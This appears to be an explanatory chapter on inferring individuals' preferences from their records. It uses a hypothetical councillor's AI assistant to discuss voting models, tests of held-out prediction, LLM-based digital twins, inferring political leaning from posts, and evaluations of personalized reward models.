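Both tests also have little power to detect departures. About 76% of Henry and Mourifié's voters chose the same party in all three races. Someone who always votes for her party will almost always pass, even if she knows nothing about the candidates' positions. Of the 366 people who split their votes, 50 (14%) violated the model. If they had picked at random among the six mixed combinations, about 17% would have. The low overall violation rate therefore mostly reflects party voting and provides little evidence about whether people compare positions.

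To fit the data, Henry and Mourifié had to add a term for candidates' other qualities, such as competence. The term had to be at least about a fifth of the average squared distance between a Democratic and a Republican candidate. Neither study can distinguish admiration for a candidate from a strategic wish for divided government, or from a respondent's faulty memory. But in a race between two candidates, a voter who cares only about who wins that race has no reason to vote against the one she prefers. The same is true of Ruth's referendum, unless she would vote no in the hope of a better measure later.

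### When people know a system is learning from them

Users of an AI system can also choose an option because of how it will affect what the system shows them later. If Ruth opens a story about a neighbor's divorce, her feed may show her ten more like it, so she might skip the story even though she would enjoy it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* models users who make this kind of sacrifice.

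As with the committee vote, users' choices would still be comparable if everyone gave the same weight to future effects. The choices would show which feed each user wanted instead of which story. But if only some users consider future effects, two people with identical clicks may want different things. One may have skipped a story because it bored her, while the other found it interesting but didn't want more like it in her feed.

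A developer could measure strategic behavior by telling a random half of users that their choices will train the system and the other half, truthfully, that they won't. To find out which users adapt, the developer would need the same people to choose under both conditions. Public records raise a similar problem once people know that assistants read them. This probably didn't affect Ruth's old petitions, but it may affect her future posts.

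### What would show that an act was sincere

The best evidence is another choice on which the competing explanations predict opposite behavior. Suppose Ruth votes against a block of 50 apartments. She should support a block of 100 if she was protesting that 50 was too few, but oppose it if she doesn't want apartments there. For the Squad's votes on border spending, the equivalent would be a vote on an otherwise identical bill with less money for detention.

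How people act when their votes could change the result is also informative. Fowler and Lewis estimate that protest votes decided only two House votes in more than a century, so most protesters could object without defeating a bill they preferred to the status quo. On the Capitol security bill, one more no vote would have produced a tie and defeated it. The three members who voted "present" may have wanted to object while letting it pass.

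The timing of a past act can suggest whether it was sincere. Ruth may have supported the station apartments to win a colleague's vote for the bus lane. If the council had already approved the bus lane, she had less to gain, although she might have been repaying a favor. A private message she sent before the vote to someone who had nothing to offer her would be better evidence than a public explanation afterward.

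The assistant could also ask Ruth how she would have voted if the bus lane hadn't been at stake and the decision had been hers alone. She might misremember or flatter herself, but her answer would at least be about the apartments rather than the bargain. Without an answer or any other evidence, the assistant should treat both explanations as possible and give the station vote less weight in its advice on the referendum.

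## Whether a profile predicts choices it has not seen

If Ruth Calder's assistant gives her station vote less weight, somebody should check whether the change improved her profile. The usual check is to count how many held-out choices the profile predicts, because a flexible model can fit almost any record it was trained on. In *Inferring Roll Call Estimates of Ideology from Campaign Contributions*, Bonica (2016) trained a model to estimate legislators' voting scores from their campaign donors. The estimates correlated with the actual scores at 0.98 for Democrats in the training data but at 0.81 for Democrats outside the training data, so the share of the variation explained fell from 96% to 66%.

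### What 85% accuracy can hide

Ten acts are too few for a proper test, so suppose Ruth and the other politicians in her state answer 400 yes-or-no policy questions. A system builds her profile from 200 of her answers and correctly predicts 170 of the other 200 (85%). Some simpler methods would have been nearly as accurate.

| Prediction based on | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer most politicians gave | 140 | 70% |
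| The average politician's profile | 142 | 71% |
| A party colleague's profile | 162 | 81% |
| The answer most of her party gave | 164 | 82% |
| Her own profile | 170 | 85% |
| Her own answers a month later | 184 | 92% |

Predicting from Ruth's party alone would have produced 36 mistakes. The profile makes 30, a reduction of 6/36, or 17%. Tausanovitch and Warshaw (2017), in *Estimating Candidates' Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress*, call this proportional reduction in error, with the party line as the baseline, the improvement over party. The gain could still be luck. If the profile and the party line give different predictions on 30 questions, and the profile is right on 18 of them, a coin flip would do at least that well 18% of the time.

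A system that reads profiles as text may predict better with any sensible profile, and testing it with the average politician's profile measures that effect. When a colleague's profile replaces Ruth's, the system gets only eight fewer answers right, so most of what it uses in Ruth's profile would also be true of her colleague.

Ruth repeats 92% of her own answers, and her profile predicts 85% of them. Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by this kind of consistency figure, which gives the profile a score of 85/92, or 92%. Simpler predictors also score high on this measure, with 89% for her party's line and 76% for the most common answer, so the profile's score doesn't show that it captures nearly everything predictable about her. It is more informative to measure how much the profile improves on the party line. The party line predicts 82% of her answers, 10 points below her own consistency,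 and the profile gains 3 of those points.

A system's accuracy can also exceed Ruth's own consistency. If she would answer yes to a question 90% of the time, two of her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a system that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. For council votes, a member's consistency is usually unknown, since councils rarely vote twice on the same motion.

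A low average error can also hide large errors for unusual people. If most people score near 4 on a seven-point personality scale, predicting 4 for everyone produces small errors on average but large ones for anyone at 1 or 7. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested language models on personality questionnaires and found that many models' predictions stayed close to what they would predict for people in general. It concludes that low average error alone is not evidence that a model has captured an individual.

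### Choosing which acts to hold out

The same profile can do well or badly depending on which choices the tester holds out.

| Held-out choices | Example for Ruth | What the system can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Random acts | The bus-lane vote | Her votes on similar subjects, and her colleagues' votes on the bus lane |
| A whole topic | Everything about housing | Links between housing and other subjects |
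| Later acts | Next year's votes | Views and alliances that haven't changed |
| A different kind of act | A private choice | Whatever public and private behavior have in common |

The tests tend to get harder further down the table, although a vote next year on a familiar subject may be easier to predict than a vote today on a new one. The referendum combines the last three difficulties because it comes after everything in Ruth's record, raises a question she has faced only indirectly, and uses a secret ballot.

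### Filling gaps in a record

Gerrish and Blei's model, which adjusts a legislator's position by issue, was given the easiest of these tests. Gerrish and Blei divided individual votes from 1999 to 2010 into six groups and predicted each group from the other five. Because they held out single votes rather than whole bills, the model could still estimate a bill's cutpoint from the other votes on it. Without issue adjustments, the one-axis model gave House members' held-out votes a typical probability of only 84.5% in 1999–2000, compared with more than 92% a decade later. Across all the data, the issue adjustments improved the model's placement of 14,347 held-out votes, worsened it for 8,304 and left the great majority unchanged.

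Most of this accuracy probably comes from party. Tausanovitch and Warshaw found that party alone accounts for 91.7% of House votes between 2001 and 2012, while a member's NOMINATE score accounts for 92.9%. NOMINATE therefore leaves about 15% fewer votes unexplained than party does (71 per 1,000 instead of 83). Both figures slightly overstate how well these methods would predict new votes, because NOMINATE scores are calculated from the same votes, and the party figure uses how each party actually split on each vote, which nobody knows beforehand.

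Ordinary people's opinions can vary more from person to person. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, converted the World Values Survey, which covers about 93,000 people in more than 70 countries, into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death." For each of 800 respondents, they gave language models up to 200 of the person's statements and asked the models to predict the person's position on 39 other questions. The table shows results with the possible answers grouped into broad sides, such as satisfied and dissatisfied.

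| Prediction based on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| The single most similar person | 69.8% |
| A group of the most similar people | 73.7% |
| A small model trained on other people's answers | 74.7% |

GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, was given 200 pieces of information about each person and still did worse than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. With finer answer options the gap grew, and GPT-4o scored 35.6% against the rule's 48.7%. The trained model did much better, but looking up people with similar answers achieved almost all of the same gain. This is good evidence that people's values follow shared patterns, though some of those patterns may be differences between countries.

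The 39 questions came from 13 subjects that each person's other answers also covered, so this too is a test of filling gaps. Participants answered each question only once, so nobody can tell how close 74.7% is to the best possible result.

### Simulated individuals

Since 2024, researchers have tried to predict people's answers by giving a language model long interviews with them, or hundreds of their survey answers, and having it imitate them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. The early simulations matched participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. In a 2026 revision,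 the team used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reported more baselines.

| Prediction based on | Accuracy | Divided by participants' consistency | Progress from most common answer to consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey, with a model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
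| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows a large gain from individual information, although every method looks good in the third column, even one that ignores the person. Another comparison supports this gain. The simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a simulation that had no information about the person 64% of the time. The simulations based on demographics agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with the no-information simulation 75% of the time.

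The researchers removed survey questions that substantially overlapped with the interview. Even so, the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Using this information to make predictions is legitimate, but it means the result depends on having asked people about related parts of their lives.

Interviews and surveys helped predict what else participants would say, but not their choices in five economic games with real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 using demographics, 0.29 using interviews and surveys, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. The simulations chose the option that earned the most money too often.

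The Twin-2K-500 dataset contains answers from about 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions on subjects such as personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Its own test, described in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), holds out 88 questions from 17 tasks. Simulations had reached 72% accuracy on that test, or 88% of people's consistency with their own earlier answers, but had not been compared with predictions from demographics. For a harder test on new questions, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

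Accuracy here is one minus the ratio of the average error to the scale's range. A seven-point scale has a range of six, so an average error of one point scores 0.83.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

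The 500 answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over the demographic facts, which included party and ideology, but they improved the correlation more. One measure can improve without the other. Suppose Ruth would answer 3 and Ann 5. Predicting 4 for both is off by one each time, and so is predicting 4 for Ruth and 6 for Ann, but only the second pair captures the difference between them. An assistant could use the second pair to judge whether Ruth is more attached to local control than Ann, but it would be less help in deciding whether Ruth is attached enough to vote no.

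*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports two kinds of correlation separately. One compares different people's answers to the same question, as in the table. The other compares one person's answers across many questions, and it can be high even if the model has learned nothing about that person. For example, almost everyone trusts their family more than strangers, so a single generic set of answers would correlate with nearly everybody's.

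Park and colleagues' survey results look far better than those of Peng and colleagues, most likely because the held-out questions were closer to the known answers. The General Social Survey asks about work, religion and politics, which the interviews also covered, whereas the 19 new studies often differed greatly from the original 500 questions. The newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, may also have helped. Peng and colleagues tried several models and never got a correlation above 0.232, but all of those models were older. Nobody has yet run both tests with the same model. Peng and colleagues' correlations were lower on political outcomes and wherever people had a socially desirable answer to give, which is worrying for Ruth's assistant.

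### From donations to votes

Predicting one kind of act from another is closer to what the assistant has to do. Tausanovitch and Warshaw tested whether a standard donation-based score could explain House votes and found almost no improvement over party. The score classified 91.8% of votes correctly, compared with 91.7% for party.

Bonica replied that donations contain the information, but the standard score summarizes them in the wrong way, by finding the axis that best explains who gives to whom. Abortion and same-sex marriage attract many donors but rarely come to a vote in Congress, so they probably count for more in donations than in roll calls. He instead trained a model to predict NOMINATE scores directly, using data on 1,718 federal legislators and about 64,000 donors who had each given to at least 15 of them. On held-out legislators, the correlation with NOMINATE rose from 0.52 to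 0.81 among Democrats and from 0.68 to 0.82 among Republicans.

Money that candidates raised before taking office predicted their later voting about as well as their votes in their first two years did. This is impressive because raising money is a different kind of act from voting. By comparison, Bonica reports within-party correlations of 0.58 and 0.51 between candidates' records in state legislatures and their scores in Congress, even though those are the same kind of act. Training on the outcome to be predicted seems to have mattered more than starting from similar behavior.

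However, the target was a score rather than individual votes, and even a legislator's actual NOMINATE score removes only about 15% of the errors that remain when votes are predicted from party alone. Predicting positions on single issues may be harder. Gerrish and Blei found little correlation in preliminary comparisons between their issue adjustments and outside sources.

Bonica's method also needs people whose donations and votes are both on record. Ballots are secret, so a model can't be trained on them, though survey answers might serve as a substitute. Bonica (2019), in *Are Donation-Based Measures of Ideology Valid Predictors of Individual-Level Policy Preferences?*, compared donors' scores with their answers to policy questions. The scores predicted views on a wide range of issues and distinguished between donors of the same party. They improved on predictions from party alone about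 as much as roll call scores do in legislatures. This counts against the idea that donations are only for show, because donors had no candidate or party to please when they answered the survey. But donors probably have more consistent views than people who don't donate, so the result may not extend to someone who has never donated.

### Guessing a party from ordinary posts

Ruth's posts are a third kind of evidence, and language models are good at extracting one fact from posts, the author's political alignment. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and a smaller model whether the author of a text was closer to the Republicans or the Democrats. The texts came from 3,511 people who had stated their party on Debate.org, a debating site, and 1,992 Reddit users. Reddit users don't state a party, so the researchers labeled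 them by whether other members of a conservative or a Democratic forum had welcomed their comments. They then removed the comments from those two forums.

The models also rated their confidence in each guess from 1 to 5. The most accurate method usually counted only the texts where a model's confidence was highest for that user. The table gives GPT-4o's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false positives and would be about 0.5 for random guesses.

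| Texts | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Political topics | 0.750 | 0.829 |
| All other topics | 0.685 | 0.799 |

On Debate.org, religion was nearly as revealing as politics, at 0.742, while sports, music and fashion revealed much less. Some useful words were not overtly political, such as "Tesla" in discussions of cars and "Taylor Swift" in discussions of music. The results held when the researchers used a stricter filter to remove political content. However, these users had all signaled their politics somewhere, and people who haven't may be harder to classify.

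Knowing a person's party is not enough to reliably predict their choices. Suppose a system guesses people's party correctly 80% of the time, and 75% of each party's members vote with their party on a measure that the two parties disagree on. The system will predict a person's vote correctly 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). Even if it always guessed the party correctly, it would reach only 75%, the same accuracy as using the person's actual party label, so the method adds nothing for Ruth, whose party is public.

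Guessing people's party from their posts mainly affects those who have never disclosed it. Lee and colleagues warn that campaigns could use such guesses to target messages at individuals, and that even careful users can reveal their party by posting about other subjects. A simple prompt can now do work that once required specialists with large datasets. An error rate of one in five would make for a poor personal assistant, but a campaign could still use the guesses, as could a government that wanted to find its opponents. People who were misclassified would have no easy way to find out.

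### What a language model may have seen already

If a language model predicts how Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez voted on the 2021 infrastructure bill, it may be recalling news reports from its training data. The prediction would then not be evidence of how good her profile is.

Language models have learned a good deal of this kind of information. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, asked three models which agency people see as more liberal in every possible pair of 123 US federal agencies. The prompt contained only the question and the agencies' names. The resulting scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with those from a 2014 survey of federal executives.

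The most reliable precaution is to predict acts that happened after the model's training ended, with web search turned off. To predict which agencies the government's 2025 layoffs would hit, Wu used models released before the layoffs began. This keeps the outcome out of the model's training data, but the researcher may already know it when choosing what to test. After many of the layoffs had happened, Wu also chose to test whether agencies with a reputation for producing knowledge were more likely to have layoffs. Writing down the predictions and the method beforehand would remove this problem.

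Another check is to give the model the person's name without the record. If it predicts just as well, the record isn't improving the predictions. Deleting the name and keeping the record is a weaker check, because a few details can identify a well-known politician.

A model's training data can also include the test question. Peng and colleagues found that their simulations showed a strong default effect in a famous experiment but not in a new experiment on the same effect. The default effect is the tendency to keep whichever option is already selected. Similarly, if the training data include a report that a bill passed on party lines, the model may predict a legislator's vote without using her profile. The problem is probably smaller for a town councillor like Ruth, but a local newspaper's report of the station vote would be enough to spoil a test on that vote.

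### Prediction and values

A profile that predicts held-out choices badly is missing something, so these tests can rule out a profile. Passing them is weaker evidence that the profile is right, because steady party pressure shifts Ruth's held-out votes too, and a profile that mistakes the pressure for her own view will still predict them well. Success with one kind of behavior also may not carry over to another, as with the simulations that predicted survey answers but failed on money games.

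If a profile predicts only slightly better than party does, that doesn't prove the profile is wrong, either. Ruth may agree with her party on nearly everything, in which case its positions describe her accurately. She may also be following the party out of obedience, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

To test whether a profile has captured what someone values, a researcher would have to change the reasons for a choice and see whether the profile predicts the person's response. Suppose several hundred councillors consider two versions of a housing measure. Both would lower rents and have the same party support, but one overrides the town's plan and the other lets the town refuse. If Ruth's profile is right that she cares about local control, she should be more willing to support the second, whereas the difference shouldn't matter to her if she is following her party.

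The researcher would record each profile's predictions in advance and tell a random half of the councillors that their answers would be published. The others would answer in private. Every councillor could also direct $100 to a group campaigning for or against the measure, so that the answer had a cost. All of them would answer again a month later, to show how much of the switching was noise.

If the profiles predicted private switches better than party colleagues' profiles did, they would have captured something the councillors really value, at least about rents and local control. If they did better only on the published answers, they would have captured only public positions. None of the studies described here ran this test. Without its result, Ruth's assistant shouldn't assume that a profile that predicts her council votes well will also predict her ballot.

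## What personalized reward models recover about individuals

Fitting a reward model to individual users is much like estimating ideal points, because the developer has to use a small number of each person's choices to place them on dimensions that everyone's choices define. The developer can measure what the personal part of the model adds by switching it off. In one test on real users' choices, the personal part added nothing measurable, although the same method worked well on simulated users with strong differences.

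### Ideal points for AI users

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, give each user an ideal point in the same space as the answers, an idea they take from the psychologist Clyde Coombs. PAL doesn't estimate each ideal point from scratch. It learns a few prototype points, p₁ to p_K, from all users together, and places each user at a weighted average of them:

a = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K,

where the weights are zero or more and add up to 1. If A and B are the positions of two answers, then

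P(A preferred to B) = σ(|B − a|² − |A − a|²).

Suppose the only axis is bluntness, with a gentle prototype at 0 and a blunt one at 2. Ruth Calder puts a weight of 0.75 on the gentle prototype and 0.25 on the blunt one, so her ideal point is 0.5. Her neighbor has the opposite weights and an ideal point of 1.5. Answer A is at 2 and answer B is at 0. Ruth's squared distance is 2.25 to A and 0.25 to B, so she prefers A with probability σ(−2), or 12%. Her neighbor prefers A with probability 88%.

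This is the spatial model used for roll call votes. On one axis, the difference in squared distances expands to 2(A − B)a − (A² − B²), which is the roll call formula βx − α with x = a, β = 2(A − B) and α = A² − B². A roll call analyst estimates β and α from the votes, while PAL calculates them from the answers' text. It first passes the embeddings through a small trained network, because distances between raw embeddings may not match which answers people consider similar. To place a new user, the developer keeps the prototypes fixed and estimates only the weights, much as Barberá placed Twitter users one at a time.

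LoRe, which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the prototype points with shared directions, each of which works as a scoring function. If e is the embedding of an answer together with its prompt, and v₁ to v_K are the directions, a user's score for the answer is

r = w₁(e · v₁) + … + w_K(e · v_K).

Suppose one direction rewards practical detail and the other rewards warmth. Answer A beats B by 2 on detail but loses by 1 on warmth. Ruth's weights are 0.2 for detail and 0.8 for warmth, so her score gap is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and she prefers A with probability 40%. Her neighbor's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a gap of 1.7 and a probability of 85%.

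LoRe's user weights correspond to an ideal point, and the gaps between answers on the shared directions correspond to discrimination parameters. But LoRe has no equivalent of α, so an answer with more of a quality the user likes always scores higher. PAL can represent someone who wants moderate bluntness by placing her ideal point at that level, while LoRe can do so only if one of the shared directions represents moderate bluntness.

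LoRe's weights also can't be negative, and they add up to 1, so with a single direction every user has a weight of 1 and gets the same scores. Suppose that direction measures bluntness, A scores 2 higher than B on it, and Ruth dislikes bluntness while her neighbor likes it. Weights of −1 and 1 would give them probabilities of 12% and 88% of preferring A, but LoRe gives both of them 88%. Adding a second direction that is the exact reverse of the first would fix this, but it would take two directions to measure one trait. More generally, if every shared direction scores A above B, no set of LoRe weights can represent a user who prefers B.

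### Switching off the personal part

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) introduces a method, RBD for short, that allows negative weights and splits them in two:

user's weights = shared weights + personal deviation.

The shared weights define the population direction. Setting every user's deviation from them to zero leaves one reward model for everybody, so comparing that model with the personalized one shows what the deviations add. Training penalizes large deviations, which keeps a user's weights near the shared ones unless her choices give good reason to move them.

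The researchers tested RBD on Community Alignment, a dataset in which people in five countries compare AI responses. They used 200 English-language users with a median of 225 comparisons each, far more than most datasets offer. A general-purpose reward model predicted 64.0% of the held-out comparisons correctly, and RBD predicted about 67%. All of that gain came from RBD's shared part. Its personal part changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, or about six fewer correct predictions out of 9,010.

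The personal part still added nothing after removal of the penalty on deviations, which could have suppressed real differences. The personal part also didn't help for the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons, or the 37 with at least 250. On the same data, LoRe fitted 99.5% of the training comparisons but predicted only 61% of the held-out ones, about three points below the base model, because it had memorized users' past choices.

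The result was similar for 1,029 PRISM users, though there was much less data on each. A direction fitted to one user predicted that user's choices about as well as a direction fitted to someone else did.

Personalization didn't help new users either. The researchers fitted RBD to 140 Community Alignment users and then added 60 new ones. The shared weights alone predicted 66.6% of the new users' choices. After the method adjusted to five comparisons from each new user, accuracy fell to 65.4%. That loss is within the margin of error (1.2 points, plus or minus 1.3), but accuracy was also slightly lower than with the shared weights alone after 10, 25 and 50 comparisons.

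### Could the method have found personal preferences?

A method may find nothing because it can't detect what is there. To check this, the researchers built 60 simulated users, each of whom liked some qualities and disliked others, and had them all judge the same pool of 1,200 responses. Users disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the distinct pairs, so no single model shared by all users could do well.

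| Model used for a simulated user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One direction for everyone | 52% |
| Another user's direction | 58% |
| The user's own direction | 91% |
| The true planted direction | 100% |

Results from these simulated users also confirm the problem with weights that can't be negative. With one shared direction, LoRe predicted 50.9% of choices and RBD predicted 89.0%. With two directions, LoRe reached 88.8%.

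In a second check, the researchers edited PRISM's own data, replacing any existing preference along one direction with strong, opposite preferences in two groups of users. RBD's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, with only 15 comparisons per user. PRISM therefore has enough data per user to reveal a strong preference of this kind.

But these planted preferences were easy to find. Even the weakest was about half the size of the typical difference between two answers, and it lay along a single direction. Real preferences are probably weaker and spread over many qualities. RBD also had trouble telling simulated users apart. In tests that varied how much the users differed, it matched about half of them to another user's planted direction. A profile can therefore predict well for one person even if it would fit someone else better.

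The researchers limit their conclusion to what RBD can recover from these two datasets with one model's embeddings, and those embeddings may leave out qualities that matter to some users. Their result doesn't show that users have no individual preferences.

### A formatting error that looked like success

LoRe had appeared to do much better than this, with held-out accuracy of about 98% using its released code. The RBD researchers found that the code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a Python list. Rejected answers therefore reached the model inside brackets and quotation marks, and this punctuation alone was enough to identify the preferred answer. When the researchers formatted both answers the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the base model. Bose and colleagues told them that the error had affected the published figures.

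The released code also mistakenly used a column of numbers from inside the network as the base model's scoring direction. The researchers corrected this too, because LoRe is meant to keep its shared directions close to that direction.

Testing on held-out choices didn't expose the formatting error, because the held-out answers had the same brackets. Testing Ruth's weights on her neighbor's choices probably would have. The brackets marked the rejected answer for every user, so Ruth's weights would have predicted her neighbor's choices almost perfectly, which shouldn't happen if the weights describe Ruth's own taste.

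### More encouraging results

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each question came with a rubric listing the points the user wanted an answer to cover. A language model wrote one answer that followed the rubric and another that avoided it. The highest accuracy any reward model reached was 75.94%, on questions about lifestyle and personal development.

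The model had no information about the user, so that figure isn't evidence of personalization. Ma and colleagues explain that users' rubrics partly overlap with what makes an answer good for anyone. Human raters also found the preferred answers somewhat more helpful in general, scoring them 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones. Simple classifiers that used only style, such as sentence length and punctuation, were right 61% to 65% of the time.

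Ma and colleagues' best evidence that personal information matters is that the same language model chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time when it received the user's actual rubric. A correct description of what someone wants from a particular answer therefore raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Inferring that description from the person's history is much harder. Giving reward models the raw history usually made them less accurate. Using a separate model to turn the history into a predicted rubric restored the lost accuracy and often produced a small gain. Ma and colleagues also trained five kinds of personalized reward model and tested each on three subjects. Information about the user improved 12 of the 15 results with a larger language model, but only 5 of 15 with a smaller one. They did not report a test with another user's history.

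Variational reward factorization, a method from Lee and colleagues, predicted real users' choices better than a model shared by all users. It represents each user as a range of plausible positions instead of a single point, and weights several shared preference types by how close they are to that range. On PRISM it predicted 61.8% of choices correctly, compared with 60.1% for the shared model, 60.8% for PAL and 60.0% for LoRe. On 40 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, it beat the shared model by 2.0 points.

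These gains may be real, but Lee and colleagues didn't isolate how much of them comes from personalization. They compared their model with a separately trained one that had a different loss and a single scoring function. With the ordinary loss, their own method's accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the shared model's. Their method's lead over PAL on new PRISM users was largest, at 1.9 points, when it had only one comparison from each user. They take this as a sign that shared patterns help place someone from very little data, but it could also mean that much of the advantage has nothing to do with the individual. Running the model with another user's comparisons would help settle the question.

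*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. Its model has 20 scoring functions, called experts, and a router that decides from the prompt how much each one counts. Training penalties encourage the router to rely on a few experts at a time and the experts to disagree with one another. To personalize the model, the researchers adjust only the router. With 50 examples, accuracy rose by 25.81 points to 72.10%. The same design without the penalties gained only 9.57 points.

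However, the "users" in this test were seven qualities, such as humor and scientific rigor, in a dataset built so that preferences reverse depending on which quality matters. The model started at about 46%, below chance, which left a lot of room to improve. On five simulated users, it gained only 2.47 points and reached 94.10%. The version without the penalties scored about 93.5% on those users before any personalization, so most of that gain only brought the model up to where the other version started.

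| Method | Whose preferences | Gain in points | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBD | 60 simulated users | 39 | One direction for everyone |
| RBD | 200 real users, Community Alignment | −0.07 | The same model without its personal part |
| Lee and colleagues | Real users, PRISM | 1.7 | A separately trained shared model |
| Lee and colleagues | 2,000 simulated users | 4.9 | A separately trained shared model |
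| Wang and colleagues | Seven qualities, such as humor | 25.8 | The same model before adjustment |
| Wang and colleagues | Five simulated users | 2.5 | The same model before adjustment |

Of these three papers, only RBD also tested another user's model. The user's own model beat another user's by 40 points on average for simulated users, but the difference was about zero for real users.

The results differ mainly because users disagree more in some tests than in others. Suppose Ruth's stable preference differs from the majority's on 5% of comparisons, and she follows it 80% of the time. On those comparisons, a perfect personal model would be right 80% of the time and a shared model 20%, so personalization would raise overall accuracy by only 3 percentage points. A method that found a third of her unusual preferences would raise it by one point. Gains of 25 points are possible only when many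 preferences differ from the majority's, as they do when researchers reverse them on purpose.

Another difference is that RBD uses fixed embeddings, whereas Lee and colleagues retrain the language model that produces them, so their method could pick up qualities that RBD misses. Both results could be right if personal preferences are real but small, and partly absent from standard embeddings. Adding written personas to a shared reward model produced gains within the margin of error, which is also consistent with this explanation.

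### Testing a personal model and knowing when to ignore it

Before an assistant uses a personal model of Ruth, its developer should compare how well that model, the shared model and another user's model predict her held-out choices. If her model beats the shared one but the other user's model does just as well, the improvement doesn't come from information specific to her. This check would probably have caught the LoRe error, and it takes little extra work because the other users' models already exist.

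Higher accuracy in predicting choices doesn't guarantee better answers, so the developer should also check the answers that the model leads to. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to pick the best of 16 candidate answers, then scored the chosen answers against users' rubrics. The model that was least accurate on their benchmark picked answers that scored second-highest among the six.

When there is little data about a user, the assistant should rely mostly on the shared model. How much of a personal estimate to keep depends on how much people really differ. An evenly balanced comparison between answers one unit apart on some quality carries information of 0.25 about the user's weight on it, so n such comparisons leave an error variance of about 4/n. If users' true weights vary around the shared weight with standard deviation τ, the best estimate keeps this share of the user's apparent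 deviation:

τ²/(τ² + 4/n).

With τ = 0.2, the share is 5% after five comparisons, 33% after 50 and 83% after 500. With τ = 1, the share is 56% after five. Developers can estimate τ from many users before they personalize anything. For the qualities that RBD could measure in Community Alignment, τ seems close to zero, which would explain why five comparisons didn't help.

The assistant's confidence should also depend on how clearly a user's weights favor one answer. Lee and colleagues calculate the average score gap m across the scoring functions, using the user's weights, and the variance v of the gaps around that average. They then predict

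P(A preferred to B) = σ(m/√(1 + πv/8)).

Suppose one function measures concern about rents and scores answer A higher by 3, while another measures local control and scores it lower by 1. If Ruth puts equal weight on both, m is 1 and v is 4, so the prediction is 65%. If both functions had favored A by 1, the prediction would have been 73%. On PRISM, this method's probabilities differed from how often users made each choice by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 8.4 for the shared model. On one of the two Reddit tests, the method did slightly worse than the shared model.

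Falling back on the shared model makes sense for qualities that most people want, such as clarity. RBD's shared part transfers well to other users. When fitted to one half of the users, it predicted the other half's choices almost as accurately as a version fitted to that other half. But the shared model would be a bad source of advice on the referendum, because people disagree about it and the model would give everyone the majority's answer. If the assistant doesn't know what Ruth wants on the referendum, it should set out both arguments or ask her.

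### Choosing what to ask

A few well-chosen questions can reveal more about a user's preferences than many ordinary comparisons. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) choose questions by the Fisher information they expect the answers to provide. They can't know the user's preferences beforehand, so they treat every option as equally likely to be chosen. With two options, the information about the user's preference for a quality is then a quarter of the squared difference between the options on that quality. The method can also focus on the predictions that matter most for a particular use.

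For Ruth's referendum, the assistant needs to estimate her weight on lower rents minus her weight on local control. Her public record contains no choice between the two. Suppose the assistant asks her n questions that each set one unit of lower rents against one unit of local control. The error variance of the difference is then about 4/n. If it instead spends half of the questions on rents alone and half on local control alone, each weight has an error variance of about 8/n, and the difference has about 16/n. Estimating the difference equally precisely therefore takes four times as many separate questions as direct comparisons.

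Schacht and colleagues tested their method on image generation, using the language model GPT-4.1-mini to simulate users who wanted styles such as watercolor or noir and chose among four images at a time. Preferences learned from the designed questions predicted about 60% of the model's held-out choices, compared with 25% for guessing, and accuracy stayed similar in the shortest runs. Preferences learned from random questions predicted less well when there was less data.

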